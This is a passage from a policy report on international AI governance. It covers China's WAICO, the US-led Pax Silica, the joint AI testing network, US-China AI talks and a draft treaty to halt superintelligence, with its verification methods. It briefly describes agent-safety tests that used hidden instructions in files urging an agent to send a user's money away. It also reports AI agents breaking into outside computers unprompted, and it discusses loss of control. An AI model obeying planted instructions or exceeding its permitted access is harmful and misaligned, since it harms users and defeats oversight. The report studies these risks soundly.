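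The second prediction was that WAICO would impose no political condition on entry. SESEC's account supports it, since the agreement is open to any state and refers only to the principles of the UN Charter. Taiwan, which China regards as a province, probably could not join.

They also predicted little overlap with the Global Partnership on AI. Only three of the 37, Brazil, Senegal and Serbia, have joined both. Serbia hosted the partnership's summit in 2024.

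### Why a developing country might join

The case for WAICO from a developing country's point of view starts with its absence from other institutions. *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper 经济日报, complains that developing countries are badly under-represented in AI governance. The newspaper has an interest in saying so, but the complaint is fair. None of the eight Western-led bodies and documents that Guey and colleagues examined puts development at the centre of its agenda, and six of them score zero for it. Most developing countries could not join the Global Partnership's founders or the G7 if they wanted to. Guterres made the point in Shanghai more strongly than Chinese officials usually do, saying "Every nation needs a seat at the table." Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him and reports that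 he also called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative.

China also offers practical help. According to Caixin Global, Xi promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, centres for applying AI in cooperation with six regional groupings, and a Chinese weather-warning system called Mazu for 30 countries. Mazu could save lives quickly in a country with frequent floods and few forecasters. The training offer is modest, at about 27 places a year for each of WAICO's other 37 members, and fewer if non-members share them.

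Some members want more than training. Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked in Shanghai for wider access to advanced models and computing power. Chinese companies already publish many of their models for anyone to download, so China can supply them easily, but countries don't have to join WAICO to get them. Computing power would be a real benefit of membership, but China's own developers are short of chips.

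Members may therefore gain more from the vote than from the technology, provided they get a vote. Guey and colleagues think WAICO is most likely to become "a caucus with an address", where developing countries agree on a position and take it to larger forums. Thirty-eight states are a fifth of the UN General Assembly. If they voted together on the future of the UN dialogue or on a new institution for frontier AI, others would have to bargain with them.

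Joining also seems to have few drawbacks. None of the known terms requires a member to change its laws or give up other partners. Kazakhstan has signed the WAICO agreement, the September call from Helsinki and Oslo, and the declaration of Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group. Kenya and South Africa have signed the first two. A government that is unsure which great power will treat it better has good reason to join institutions led by both, though one of them may later make it choose.

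### What China gains and what it pays

As founder and host, China can shape the organisation's agenda before other members have appointed their delegates. China also gains standing because its officials can now point to a treaty while Washington opposes new international bodies. According to TNW, an Asian diplomat told Reuters that China "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries".

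The commercial gains could last longer. Suppose a ministry in Laos sends its engineers to China to learn to run Chinese models on Chinese chips, then bases its purchasing rules on WAICO's technical standards. A Chinese supplier meets those rules at no extra cost, while an American one has to adapt its product. After a few years, without any coercion, the ministry has software and staff that would be expensive to replace. SESEC compares WAICO to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad, and leaves open whether members will have a real choice of standards or end up adopting Chinese ones.

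How much China must contribute depends on what members ask for. As SESEC points out, most members have limited technical abilities, so China will have to provide most of the teachers, equipment and money. Chinese developers competing with the United States cannot use the advanced chips that China sets aside for Cambodia or Togo. If China refuses members' requests, they may conclude that the organisation offers little besides conferences.

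Leading the organisation also has diplomatic drawbacks for China. A separate organisation in Shanghai, however open, makes it harder to believe China's claim that AI governance belongs at the UN. And if the Council turns out to have equal votes, China will sometimes lose, or will have to pressure smaller members and damage the reputation it is trying to build.

### Standards, safety and rival blocs

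Critics of WAICO worry first that China will set the agenda whatever the formal rules are. The comparison with Intelsat suggests they are right to worry, at least about the early years. Even without special voting rights, a Chinese-funded Secretariat in Shanghai could have as much influence over proposals as Comsat had. Intelsat's members had a promise of renegotiation. No comparable promise is known for WAICO, so the smaller members would do well to ask for one before they ratify.

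They also object that WAICO pays little attention to safety. The agreement mentions reducing risks and making AI safe and trustworthy, and the 2025 action plan lists "safety and controllability" among its principles. But none of the three priorities involves testing frontier models, reporting incidents or checking what developers do. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on October 26, 2026* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Guo restated a principle that Chinese officials often repeat, saying that China advocates respect for every country's "digital sovereignty" and that all countries have a right to the basic capabilities for developing AI independently. An organisation built on that view would find it hard to send inspectors into a member's data centre or to ask a member to go without a dangerous model.

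Supporters can reply that training people also improves safety. A hospital network in Sudan that has no staff able to install a software fix is vulnerable to any attacker with a good AI model, wherever the model comes from. This is a strong argument for teaching people to defend their systems. It does not address the concern about frontier development in China and the United States, and it gets weaker as the organisation moves from sharing skills to sharing powerful models, because those can help attackers too.

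WAICO could still take on more. In Shanghai, Guterres called for mutually recognised governance standards covering model testing, risk identification and legal liability. As an organisation that harmonises technical standards, WAICO could start with these. If Chinese developers agreed to run a common test for dangerous abilities on their own models, that would do more for safety than anything now on WAICO's list. China would have to support the test, since no other member could make Chinese companies comply.

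The third objection is that WAICO will deepen the split between an American and a Chinese camp. Guey and colleagues see a second centre forming in AI governance. Separate standards would raise costs for everyone, and, more seriously, a discovery about a dangerous model in one camp might never reach the other. The split is loose so far. WAICO does not ask its members to leave other organizations, and a state like Kazakhstan could carry information between the two camps. The split would harden if Washington made access to its chips conditional on leaving WAICO, or if Beijing reserved its best models for members.

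### What American membership would do

China has said repeatedly that it welcomes more members. *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), a podcast from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, devoted a segment to how China and the United States might work together inside WAICO. The American government has shown no interest, and it also faces a legal obstacle. WAICO's members include Russia and Iran, and American law has for years restricted the export of advanced technology to both, so the United States could hardly take part in a service that matches AI suppliers with Iranian buyers.

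If the United States joined anyway and votes were equal, it would be one of 39 members in a group where China has many more friends. It would lend the organisation the prestige of the world's leading AI power and get very little control in return, which is roughly why the Soviet Union turned down Intelsat. It would also appear to accept that development and sovereignty come first. If votes followed contributions, the United States could match or outweigh China by paying more, and the organisation would change a good deal. China is unlikely to choose that rule if it expects the United States to join, because it would then have built the organisation for its rival's benefit.

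The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China founded in Beijing in 2016, gives some evidence of what outsiders can achieve. Britain, France and Germany decided to join in 2015, against American advice, while governments were still negotiating its rules. The bank adopted environmental and social standards close to those of the World Bank and financed many of its early projects jointly with it. European pressure was probably one reason, along with China's wish for a good credit rating. But China still led the bank and kept about a quarter of the votes, enough to block the most important decisions.

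They had leverage because they arrived early and because a bank needs lenders' confidence. WAICO's founding text is already signed, but much about how it will work seems undecided, so an American offer to join would have more influence now than in a few years. To gain anything for safety, the United States would have to attach a condition, such as a working group on frontier models in which both countries report serious incidents. Without such a condition, American membership would mostly legitimise the organisation as it is, because none of its current work would slow or check the development of frontier AI in either country.

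Observer status would let the United States find out, with less commitment, whether China would agree to such a group. The Council can offer this status to any state, and the United States has long had a comparable position at CERN. American officials could attend meetings, argue for common tests and talk to the members that also belong to Pax Silica, without endorsing the charter or contributing technology.

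## Pax Silica and the AI safety institute network: groupings led by the United States

In June 2026, three weeks before China's partners signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai, the United States held a summit in Washington for Pax Silica, a group of countries that want to secure the chips, minerals and energy that AI needs. The United States had also launched a network of government institutes that test AI models in November 2024. It firmly leads Pax Silica, but since 2025 it has left most of the network's work to others.

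### Pax Silica

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025. The group had nine signatories when Jacob Helberg, the official in charge of it, spoke at the Hudson Institute early in 2026, and 24 by the end of its second summit, on 25 and 26 June. Tanner and colleagues name the ten newcomers as Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, the European Union, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands and Panama. The earlier signatories include the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Taiwan endorsed the group's principles in a separate statement.

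Pax Silica's members sign a declaration that is not legally binding, and the United States makes further agreements with each of them separately. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, calls this a hub-and-spoke model and likes its flexibility, because Washington can draw on each partner's strengths. He also reports critics' complaints that the group is unfocused, is centred on the United States, and leaves out Canada and Mexico. In a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues, several participants wondered what Pax Silica had to offer, since it had published no framework or roadmap.

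At the June summit the United States and 34 other countries also signed a separate text on AI policy, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs). The signatories say they want to "champion a pro-growth regulatory environment", attract private investment and explore exporting AI technology together. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises this as a commitment to growth over strict regulation. The signatories do not promise to test models for dangerous abilities or report accidents. They outnumber the 20 countries that called for control of frontier AI three months later, though signing either text requires little of a government.

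Ten members made further commitments on 15 November at a "founders retreat" in San Francisco. According to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), they agreed to protect infrastructure, such as ports, power networks and data systems, and sensitive technologies, such as parts and know-how that would give a hostile country a military advantage. They also proposed five working groups, including one on the security and resilience of AI. None of the members that joined in June signed the declaration, so it does not include the Netherlands, where ASML is based.

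Pax Silica has little money so far. The State Department announced in March 2026 that it intended to put $250 million of foreign aid into a Pax Silica Fund and hoped that private and sovereign wealth funds would add to it. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) found no record of how much of the money Congress had approved or the department had spent. The $250 million would cover six days of what Anthropic pays to rent one cluster of chips.

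The first project, worth up to $50 million, is a cargo-tracking system that would start in Panama. It would verify shipments cryptographically, use AI to flag risky ones and speed the rest through customs. Bean points out that it could also help enforce export controls on AI chips. This would be useful because smugglers appear to have moved many chips, but the system would track only crates and could not show how the chips were used afterwards. Bureaucracy Times could not confirm by mid-November that anyone had won the contract.

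### Three rounds of joint testing

The testing network's ten members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. It began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, chaired by the United States. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

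Members have published three joint exercises. In late 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model the same tests of mathematics, reading and general knowledge. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes explained that the three teams recorded every choice that might affect the scores, such as how much randomness to allow in the answers, and used two software platforms. They wanted to know how much such choices change a result, which governments need to know before they can rely on one another's tests.

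The next exercise, in 2025, tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it and six other members took part, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

Later that year nine members tested agents, AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the part that Singapore led, on fraud and leaks of private information. Some tasks were openly harmful, such as finding a fake passport, and the agent passed only if it refused. Others were harmless requests that put the user at risk, such as reading a file that contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger, or posting a batch of messages, one of which included a password.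 The testers gave two unnamed models 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The larger model passed about 46 per cent of the time and the smaller one about 23 per cent.

Low scores did not always mean dangerous behaviour, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless request or by not managing to use the tools. The sample was small, each test ran once, and newer models have since overtaken these two, so the findings about method matter more than the scores. Two other AI models graded the agents, and people checked the grades. Depending on the language, one grader disagreed with the people on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks and the other on 23 to 41 per cent. The graders were usually too lenient, and they judged a request to move money out of stolen accounts to be harmless. If an international body used graders of this quality to decide which models were safe to sell, companies could reasonably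 dispute many of its decisions.

The graders did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found that the countries best placed to notice such errors had the least control over the tests. The institutes in charge of each exercise also ran the models. Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks and translated others, but there is no record that Kenya or Canada ran a model. Both may have preferred this division of labour. But it meant that some members had to rely on the leading institutes' accounts of what the models did, a problem that a shared testing network might have solved.

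In July 2026 the network, now abbreviated NAAIMES, met in Seoul and completed its first guide to good practice, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). In the guide, NAAIMES (2026) advises independent evaluators on how to choose tests and make their results comparable. Members plan to work on agents next. No developer has to submit a model to the network or wait for its results.

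### What changed in Washington

The United States took part in the first joint exercise but not in the other two, most likely because the presidency changed in January 2025. The new administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, six months before the network dropped "safety" from its name. The United States still has some influence on the network, since the network's 2026 guide builds on one by the American standards agency.

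American officials still test models, but mostly without foreign partners. Tanner and colleagues report that the Center agreed in May 2026 to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, as it already did for Anthropic and OpenAI. The presidential order of 2 June, which set up the voluntary scheme of 30-day access, put the Treasury and two security agencies in charge and gave the standards agency only a consulting role. Officials decide in a classified process which models the scheme covers. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, November 2026) reports that the government would not disclose details.

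The administration has also obtained voluntary commitments from companies. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI in general. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The accord has no foreign members, so other governments have no say in the scope of the audits and no right to see the results.

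Google and Meta accepted these terms but did not sign the Paris declaration. Washington evidently has more influence over American developers than foreign governments do. Other countries therefore have good reason to want the United States in any institution they build, but American officials also have a reason to think they can manage without one.

### Why a great power might prefer to lead

A country that leads a group can move quickly. Pax Silica gained 24 signatories in less than seven months, while the treaty for the International Atomic Energy Agency took three and a half years. Pax Silica had the easier task, because governments sign a non-binding declaration more readily than a treaty that allows inspections. But a small group can also begin modestly and add duties as its members learn to work together, as the ten countries in San Francisco are trying to do.

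A leader can also control who sees sensitive information. To test whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon, evaluators need questions and answers that would also help an attacker. Canada's institute has argued that evaluators should publish their aims and methods but withhold this material. Ten governments that work together closely might share it among themselves, but in a body open to every state, Iran and Russia would have the same claim to it as Canada.

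Many governments want American AI chips, which gives the United States an advantage that no neutral institution has. The United Nations, for example, can offer advice and a seat at a meeting, but it does not control the supply of chips. Washington could sell them only to countries that guard their data centres properly, report serious incidents and require tests of powerful models. A country that refused these conditions would have few good alternatives.

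Finally, countries that already trust one another can write stricter rules. An inspector from an allied government is less likely to be a spy, and allies who quarrel over a test result have other ties they want to preserve. A rule agreed between the United States and its allies would also apply where most frontier developers work. Even a weak rule for those developers might prevent more harm than a strict one that covered only countries with no frontier developers.

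An American club could promote safety in the ways these arguments describe, but Pax Silica has not tried to. The 35 countries that signed its AI statement favoured lighter regulation, and nobody has announced safety conditions on access to the group's technology. Its membership is also a poor fit for the argument about trust, since Kazakhstan belongs to both Pax Silica and WAICO, while Canada, one of the Five Eyes, belongs to neither.

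### The withdrawal of June 2026

Countries that follow a leader depend on decisions they don't help make. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The Pax Silica summit took place during those 19 days, so ten governments and institutions joined a group that promised secure access to AI technology while the United States was keeping two of the best models off the market.

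A government that thinks a model is dangerous should be able to stop its sale quickly, which might one day prevent a disaster. But the declaration was non-binding, so it gave partners no right to a warning or an explanation. A hospital in Germany or a bank in Singapore that had built its systems on either model would have had to find a replacement within days. Tanner and colleagues heard that some companies are turning to Chinese models where American ones are hard to get or too expensive, and that others are using both.

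The ten governments in San Francisco spoke of mutually beneficial access to new technology but made no firm promise about supply. The United States could offer one while keeping its power to act in an emergency. It could, for example, tell allied governments its reasons in confidence on the day of an order, and let hospitals and other essential users keep running an existing model, under supervision, while they looked for a substitute. Washington would give up some freedom of action, but Pax Silica would become a safer choice for a country deciding which supplier to depend on for the next ten years.

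Dependence also affects how well followers can bargain. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* argues that Europe weakens its position by having no coherent semiconductor policy, and that American strategy treats a divided Europe as easier to manage. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) is more hopeful, saying that the EU's signature will strengthen supply chains and create business for European companies. Germany, Greece and the Netherlands also signed separately. Under a hub-and-spoke model, the Dutch government may end up discussing ASML's machines, Europe's best source of leverage, bilaterally with Washington.

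A government that joins a US-led grouping in the hope of investment may also find that its voters object to the form the investment takes. Pax Silica's plans include an industrial hub in the Philippines, which Bean sees as a good site for packaging chips and refining minerals. Maxwell (2026), in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF*, reported that the hub would cover about 3,000 football fields and that tens of thousands of Filipinos were protesting against it.

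### Will China's side close ranks?

A club can also push the countries outside it together. After the San Francisco meeting, *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in the official Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accused the signatories of building "an exclusive small circle" and blockading the AI supply chain. One would expect an official newspaper to object, but the complaint has some basis, because the declaration does aim to keep sensitive technology away from hostile countries.

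Li Qiang proposed WAICO five months before Pax Silica existed, so Pax Silica did not cause China to found it. American limits on chip exports are older than both and probably influenced Beijing more. Pax Silica could still deepen the division between the United States and China. If trusted shippers pass quickly through customs in Panama while others wait, companies will have a reason to avoid Chinese suppliers, and trade will become more expensive for countries that use both sides' technology.

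For safety, the division matters most in testing. China does not belong to the testing network, and in July 2026 a Chinese state research academy launched its own initiative at a UN summit in Geneva, inviting organisations worldwide to pool their methods for evaluating models. Two groups working separately may spot more errors than one. But if they define a dangerous ability differently, a Chinese result will mean little to an American official, and it will be harder to write an agreement to pause when a model passes a certain test. Kenya could help a little, since it belongs to the testing network and has signed the WAICO agreement.

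### Belfield's four institutions

Belfield thinks an American-led project should be one part of a larger system, alongside the inspection agency and chip agreement described earlier, and domestic regulation.

| Part | What it would do | What existed in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic regulation | Make developers assess risks before large training runs and pass tests before release | In the United States, mostly voluntary promises, along with state laws such as California's |
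| International AI agency | Check that each country enforces its rules | A testing network without powers |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Deny advanced chips to countries the agency has not certified | American export controls and a planned cargo-tracking system |
| US-led allied partnership | Train frontier models jointly in secure facilities | Nothing |

Domestic regulation comes first because only a government can give orders to the companies on its territory. A developer would have to notify its government before a large training run and later show that the run was acceptably safe, much as the builder of a nuclear power station does. Auditors would also look for undeclared runs. In one method that Belfield describes, an auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be in use for secret training. The auditor learns whether the chip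 is in use, but not what it is computing.

Other governments cannot see whether a country enforces its domestic rules, so even good rules do not reassure them. Belfield therefore also proposes an international agency, which he hopes will grow out of the testing network. It would start with joint evaluations and eventually try out inspections of data centres.

The agency could not punish a country that ignored it, so the chips agreement would supply the penalty through export controls. To prevent smuggling, each advanced chip would have a unique number in a registry, and auditors would trace it from owner to owner. The chips agreement would in turn need the agency to judge impartially which countries had met the standard. Without that judgement, export controls would reflect which countries Washington favoured.

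The allied partnership is meant to deal with competition between developers that all follow the rules. Belfield expected frontier training to become too expensive for all but the richest companies and states, and thought that governments and companies could share the cost of a joint project. He argued that this would be more secure and more legitimate than projects run by individual companies or one country. It would start with a pilot, expand if the pilot went well and gradually absorb its members' other frontier projects. Here too, the reward for joining would be access to chips.

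Belfield thinks the four parts can arrive separately, with each creating pressure for the next as governments notice loopholes and free riders. Progress has been less smooth in the two years since he wrote. In September 2024 an American presidential order required developers to report their largest training runs. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, and his order of June 2026 expressly rules out compulsory licensing. But the withdrawal of Anthropic's models shows that the government can still block a release. Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice, but an international agency could hardly certify a system whose rules are partly secret.

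The argument that a partnership is needed to share costs has also weakened, because American companies have found the money privately. Belfield expected hundreds of billions of dollars of investment by 2030, and five of these companies may spend more than that in 2026 alone.

A deeper problem with his system is that its main penalty would not work on the United States. Washington decides who may buy American-designed chips. Taiwan, which makes them, could in theory refuse to supply the United States if it were uncertified, but would be very unlikely to do so while it relies on the United States for its defence. The agreement could discipline middle powers that want American chips, but American compliance would in practice be voluntary.

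China could resist the penalty for a different reason. It can make its own chips, though they are weaker. Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries to the last phase of the allied partnership, after the partnership has absorbed the other projects. By then Chinese leaders would have spent years watching their rivals pool money, chips and scientists in a project closed to China, which would have given them a strong reason to build up their own.

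## A direct agreement between the United States and China

Belfield would leave agreements with adversaries until an allied project was well established. The United States and China could instead negotiate with each other first. They took a small step toward this in September 2026, when President Trump and President Xi agreed in Washington to hold talks on the risks of AI and to open a channel for warning each other of accidents. Four researchers had published a far more ambitious plan in November 2025, a draft treaty under which the two countries would jointly stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental tasks.

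### What each government announced in September

American and Chinese officials held an earlier round of talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, during Joe Biden's presidency. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the Chinese side seemed to treat the talks as one way to steady the whole relationship, much like past talks on climate. The American side, led by the National Security Council and the State Department, wanted a specialised discussion of risk.

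The new talks grew out of trade negotiations. Chen (2026) reported in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the first official discussions devoted to AI in Trump's second term. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September, and that the two sides excluded chip export controls from the discussion. China's commerce ministry called this the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026)). One advantage of this arrangement was that the negotiators already knew one another and met often, but a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt talks about safety.

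After the summit, each government published a list of results. The American list is the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and its wording on AI appears in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese list is Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

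| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Purpose of the channel | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

The White House also announced that both leaders would use the term "super intelligence" instead of "AI". The Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. The new term could complicate a later treaty, because if American officials call all AI "super intelligence", they will have no separate term for the much more powerful systems that a ban on superintelligence would cover.

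Neither list explains how the channel would work. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would have to tell the other. Analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) saw no major breakthrough at the summit but thought its working groups might keep disputes from escalating.

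On 29 September, Trump said that he did not want to govern AI together with Xi, because doing so would make it harder for American companies to stay ahead of Chinese ones (KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*). This is consistent with the agreement, since a government can want to hear about its rival's accidents and still refuse any rule that would slow its own companies.

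### The Shenzhen summit

Bessent described the dialogue again in a speech in New York on 10 November. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, presented the speech as a launch, although both governments had announced the dialogue in September. Bessent added that he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

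Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the United States further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Trump told NBC that the two leaders thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). At a wider meeting of Pacific Rim leaders the same day, he opposed global rules that might constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

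The most specific result came from Bessent the next day. He said the presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The official Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), reports that Xi asked for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, but mentions no agreement about military decisions.

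Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version is broader and would cover any major operation. It would also be very hard to check, because a drone that waits for an officer's approval looks the same as one that does not, and an army could remove the requirement by changing the software.

It is still unclear whether the dialogue held a separate session in November and whether the channel is working. Xinhua's account of Shenzhen mentions neither, and Bessent's reported remarks afterwards do not answer either question. Three days before those remarks, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

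### What a warning is worth

An incident channel could keep an accident caused by an AI agent from being treated as an attack. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported that their AI agents broke into outside computers without being told to. If an American AI agent did this to a Chinese power company, Chinese engineers would see an intrusion coming from the United States and could not easily tell whether it was deliberate. A call within the hour, with enough technical detail to let them shut the agent out, might stop the damage and prevent a reprisal.

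An American official can make that call only after learning of the incident, which depends on the company. The official also needs a rule about what to report. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece that the Geneva Centre for Security Policy republished, suggests a list that includes stolen models, harmful cyberattacks by autonomous systems, failed biological safeguards and serious loss of control. It favours a reporting deadline of about 72 hours. That may be soon enough for a theft, but an uncontrolled agent in a power company's network could do harm in minutes.

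Governments may also prefer to stay silent, because sending an alert means admitting a failure, giving the rival information about a company's technology and inviting a claim for compensation. A channel is also useless if the other side doesn't answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter had shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

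The same opinion piece is optimistic that the two countries are converging. It argues that very different governments now worry about the same few dangers, namely cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation and systems that escape their operators' control. This fairly describes what governments write, but the two countries could agree on every danger and still race. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University implied this when she told ABC News that both want to avoid catastrophe and both value AI for competition, which "makes it very difficult to take aggressive action together" (ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026)).

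### A draft treaty against superintelligence

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out a draft treaty on the assumption that both governments have come to fear superintelligence more than they fear each other. They wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligence built with anything like present methods to escape human control and quite possibly cause human extinction. They argue that even a 10 per cent chance of that outcome would justify halting development, perhaps for decades, until researchers know how to build such systems safely.

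They start with the two great powers because of how soon other developers would catch up if fewer states paused. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody restrained the rest of the world, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. The treaty therefore has to cover every country eventually, but the United States and China would lead it.

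The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council governing the agreement, and a technical body would coordinate the restrictions and checks. The council could admit other states with significant power or leverage over AI, though Scher and colleagues want to keep it small so that it can change the rules quickly. With only two members, either could block any decision unless the rules gave one a casting vote.

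The main limits apply to training, which they measure by the total number of arithmetic operations.

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |
| Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | Free |
| Keeping chips equal to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100s in one place | Allowed only in a monitored facility |

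These are strict limits. Many governments that regulate by compute set their threshold near 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times higher, and use it only to decide which models to scrutinize. Two well-known models of 2025, the Chinese DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ operations, so training either again would be illegal. Sixteen H100s fit in two standard servers and cost about $500,000 in 2025. A university department that already had two such servers and bought a third would have to move them to a monitored site.

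The draft's other large restriction is on research, because a ban on big training runs would achieve little if researchers kept finding ways to get the same ability from small ones. It forbids work that advances towards superintelligence and work that would undermine the checks, such as new ways to hide a training run.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would mean forgoing useful technology, giving up the American lead, exposing some secrets to inspectors, hurting industry and financial markets, and creating some new opportunities for authoritarian rule. They also accept that the political will for it does not exist yet, and propose a version that governments could introduce in stages.

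### How one side would check the other

If the treaty were in force, American and Chinese officials would each want to know whether the other country was keeping it.

Verification begins with the chips that already exist. China orders its companies to declare them, and American officials compare the declarations with sales records, electricity use, satellite pictures, whistleblowers' accounts and what their own spies have learned. If a building looks suspicious, they ask for a challenge inspection, a visit to a site the inspectors choose. Next, officials count new chips as they leave the factory, so that none can disappear on the way to a customer. All large groups of chips then move to monitored facilities, where inspectors at first have continuous physical access. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips might do much of the monitoring.

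The treaty would still let companies run existing models for their customers, so inspectors inside a facility would need to determine whether the chips are doing that or training. Training ties thousands of chips into one job and requires them to exchange huge amounts of data constantly, while answering customers' requests takes only small groups of chips that exchange little data with other groups. An inspector can therefore rule out most large training runs by measuring or limiting the traffic between groups, without reading the data itself.

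This clue has become less reliable. In reinforcement learning, a method that developers now use heavily, a model attempts many tasks and learns from the successful attempts. Most of the computing goes into producing the attempts, which looks much like the computing used to serve customers. Engineers are also getting better at training models over slow connections.

A larger weakness is that the accounting nuclear inspectors use works for chips only if the starting number is known. A single H100 can sustain about 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly half its peak speed at low precision, so a run of 10²⁶ operations in 30 days would take about 39,000 of them. Epoch AI estimates that the chips smuggled into China amount to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s, a gap of 1.3 million. If the treaty's first count were that uncertain, the uncounted chips could support more than thirty such runs at once.

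That comparison somewhat overstates the danger, because 39,000 chips need around 50 megawatts of electricity and a good deal of cooling, which intelligence agencies have a fair chance of noticing. A small violation would be harder to detect. Crossing the draft's strict limit in a month would take only about 390 chips, worth some $12 million, and half a megawatt, which an ordinary factory could hide. So the checks would work best against the runs that matter most today, and would be weakest just above the legal limit. Whether they are good enough depends on how much a developer can do with a small run.

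New chips also raise a political difficulty. Factories in Taiwan, which Beijing regards as a province, package nearly all advanced chips. China would therefore want its own people, or people it trusted, at the gates of those factories, and the United States would want the same at Chinese ones.

Research is even harder to monitor. Scher and colleagues suggest interviewing scientists and protecting whistleblowers, among other methods. These might have worked well when a secret project needed hundreds of talented people, any of whom could talk. But AI agents now do much of that work, and they do not resign or talk to inspectors. A secret project today would need fewer people and more computing power, which makes counting chips more important.

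Zaidi and Dafoe found a conflict between transparency and security in the Baruch Plan, because inspectors in 1946 would have shown American generals where to bomb. The conflict would be milder here in one respect, since large data centres are already visible from space. But inspectors could take trained models and unpublished methods, and a company would have to let representatives of its main foreign rival work beside both.

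### Whether the limits of 2025 still hold

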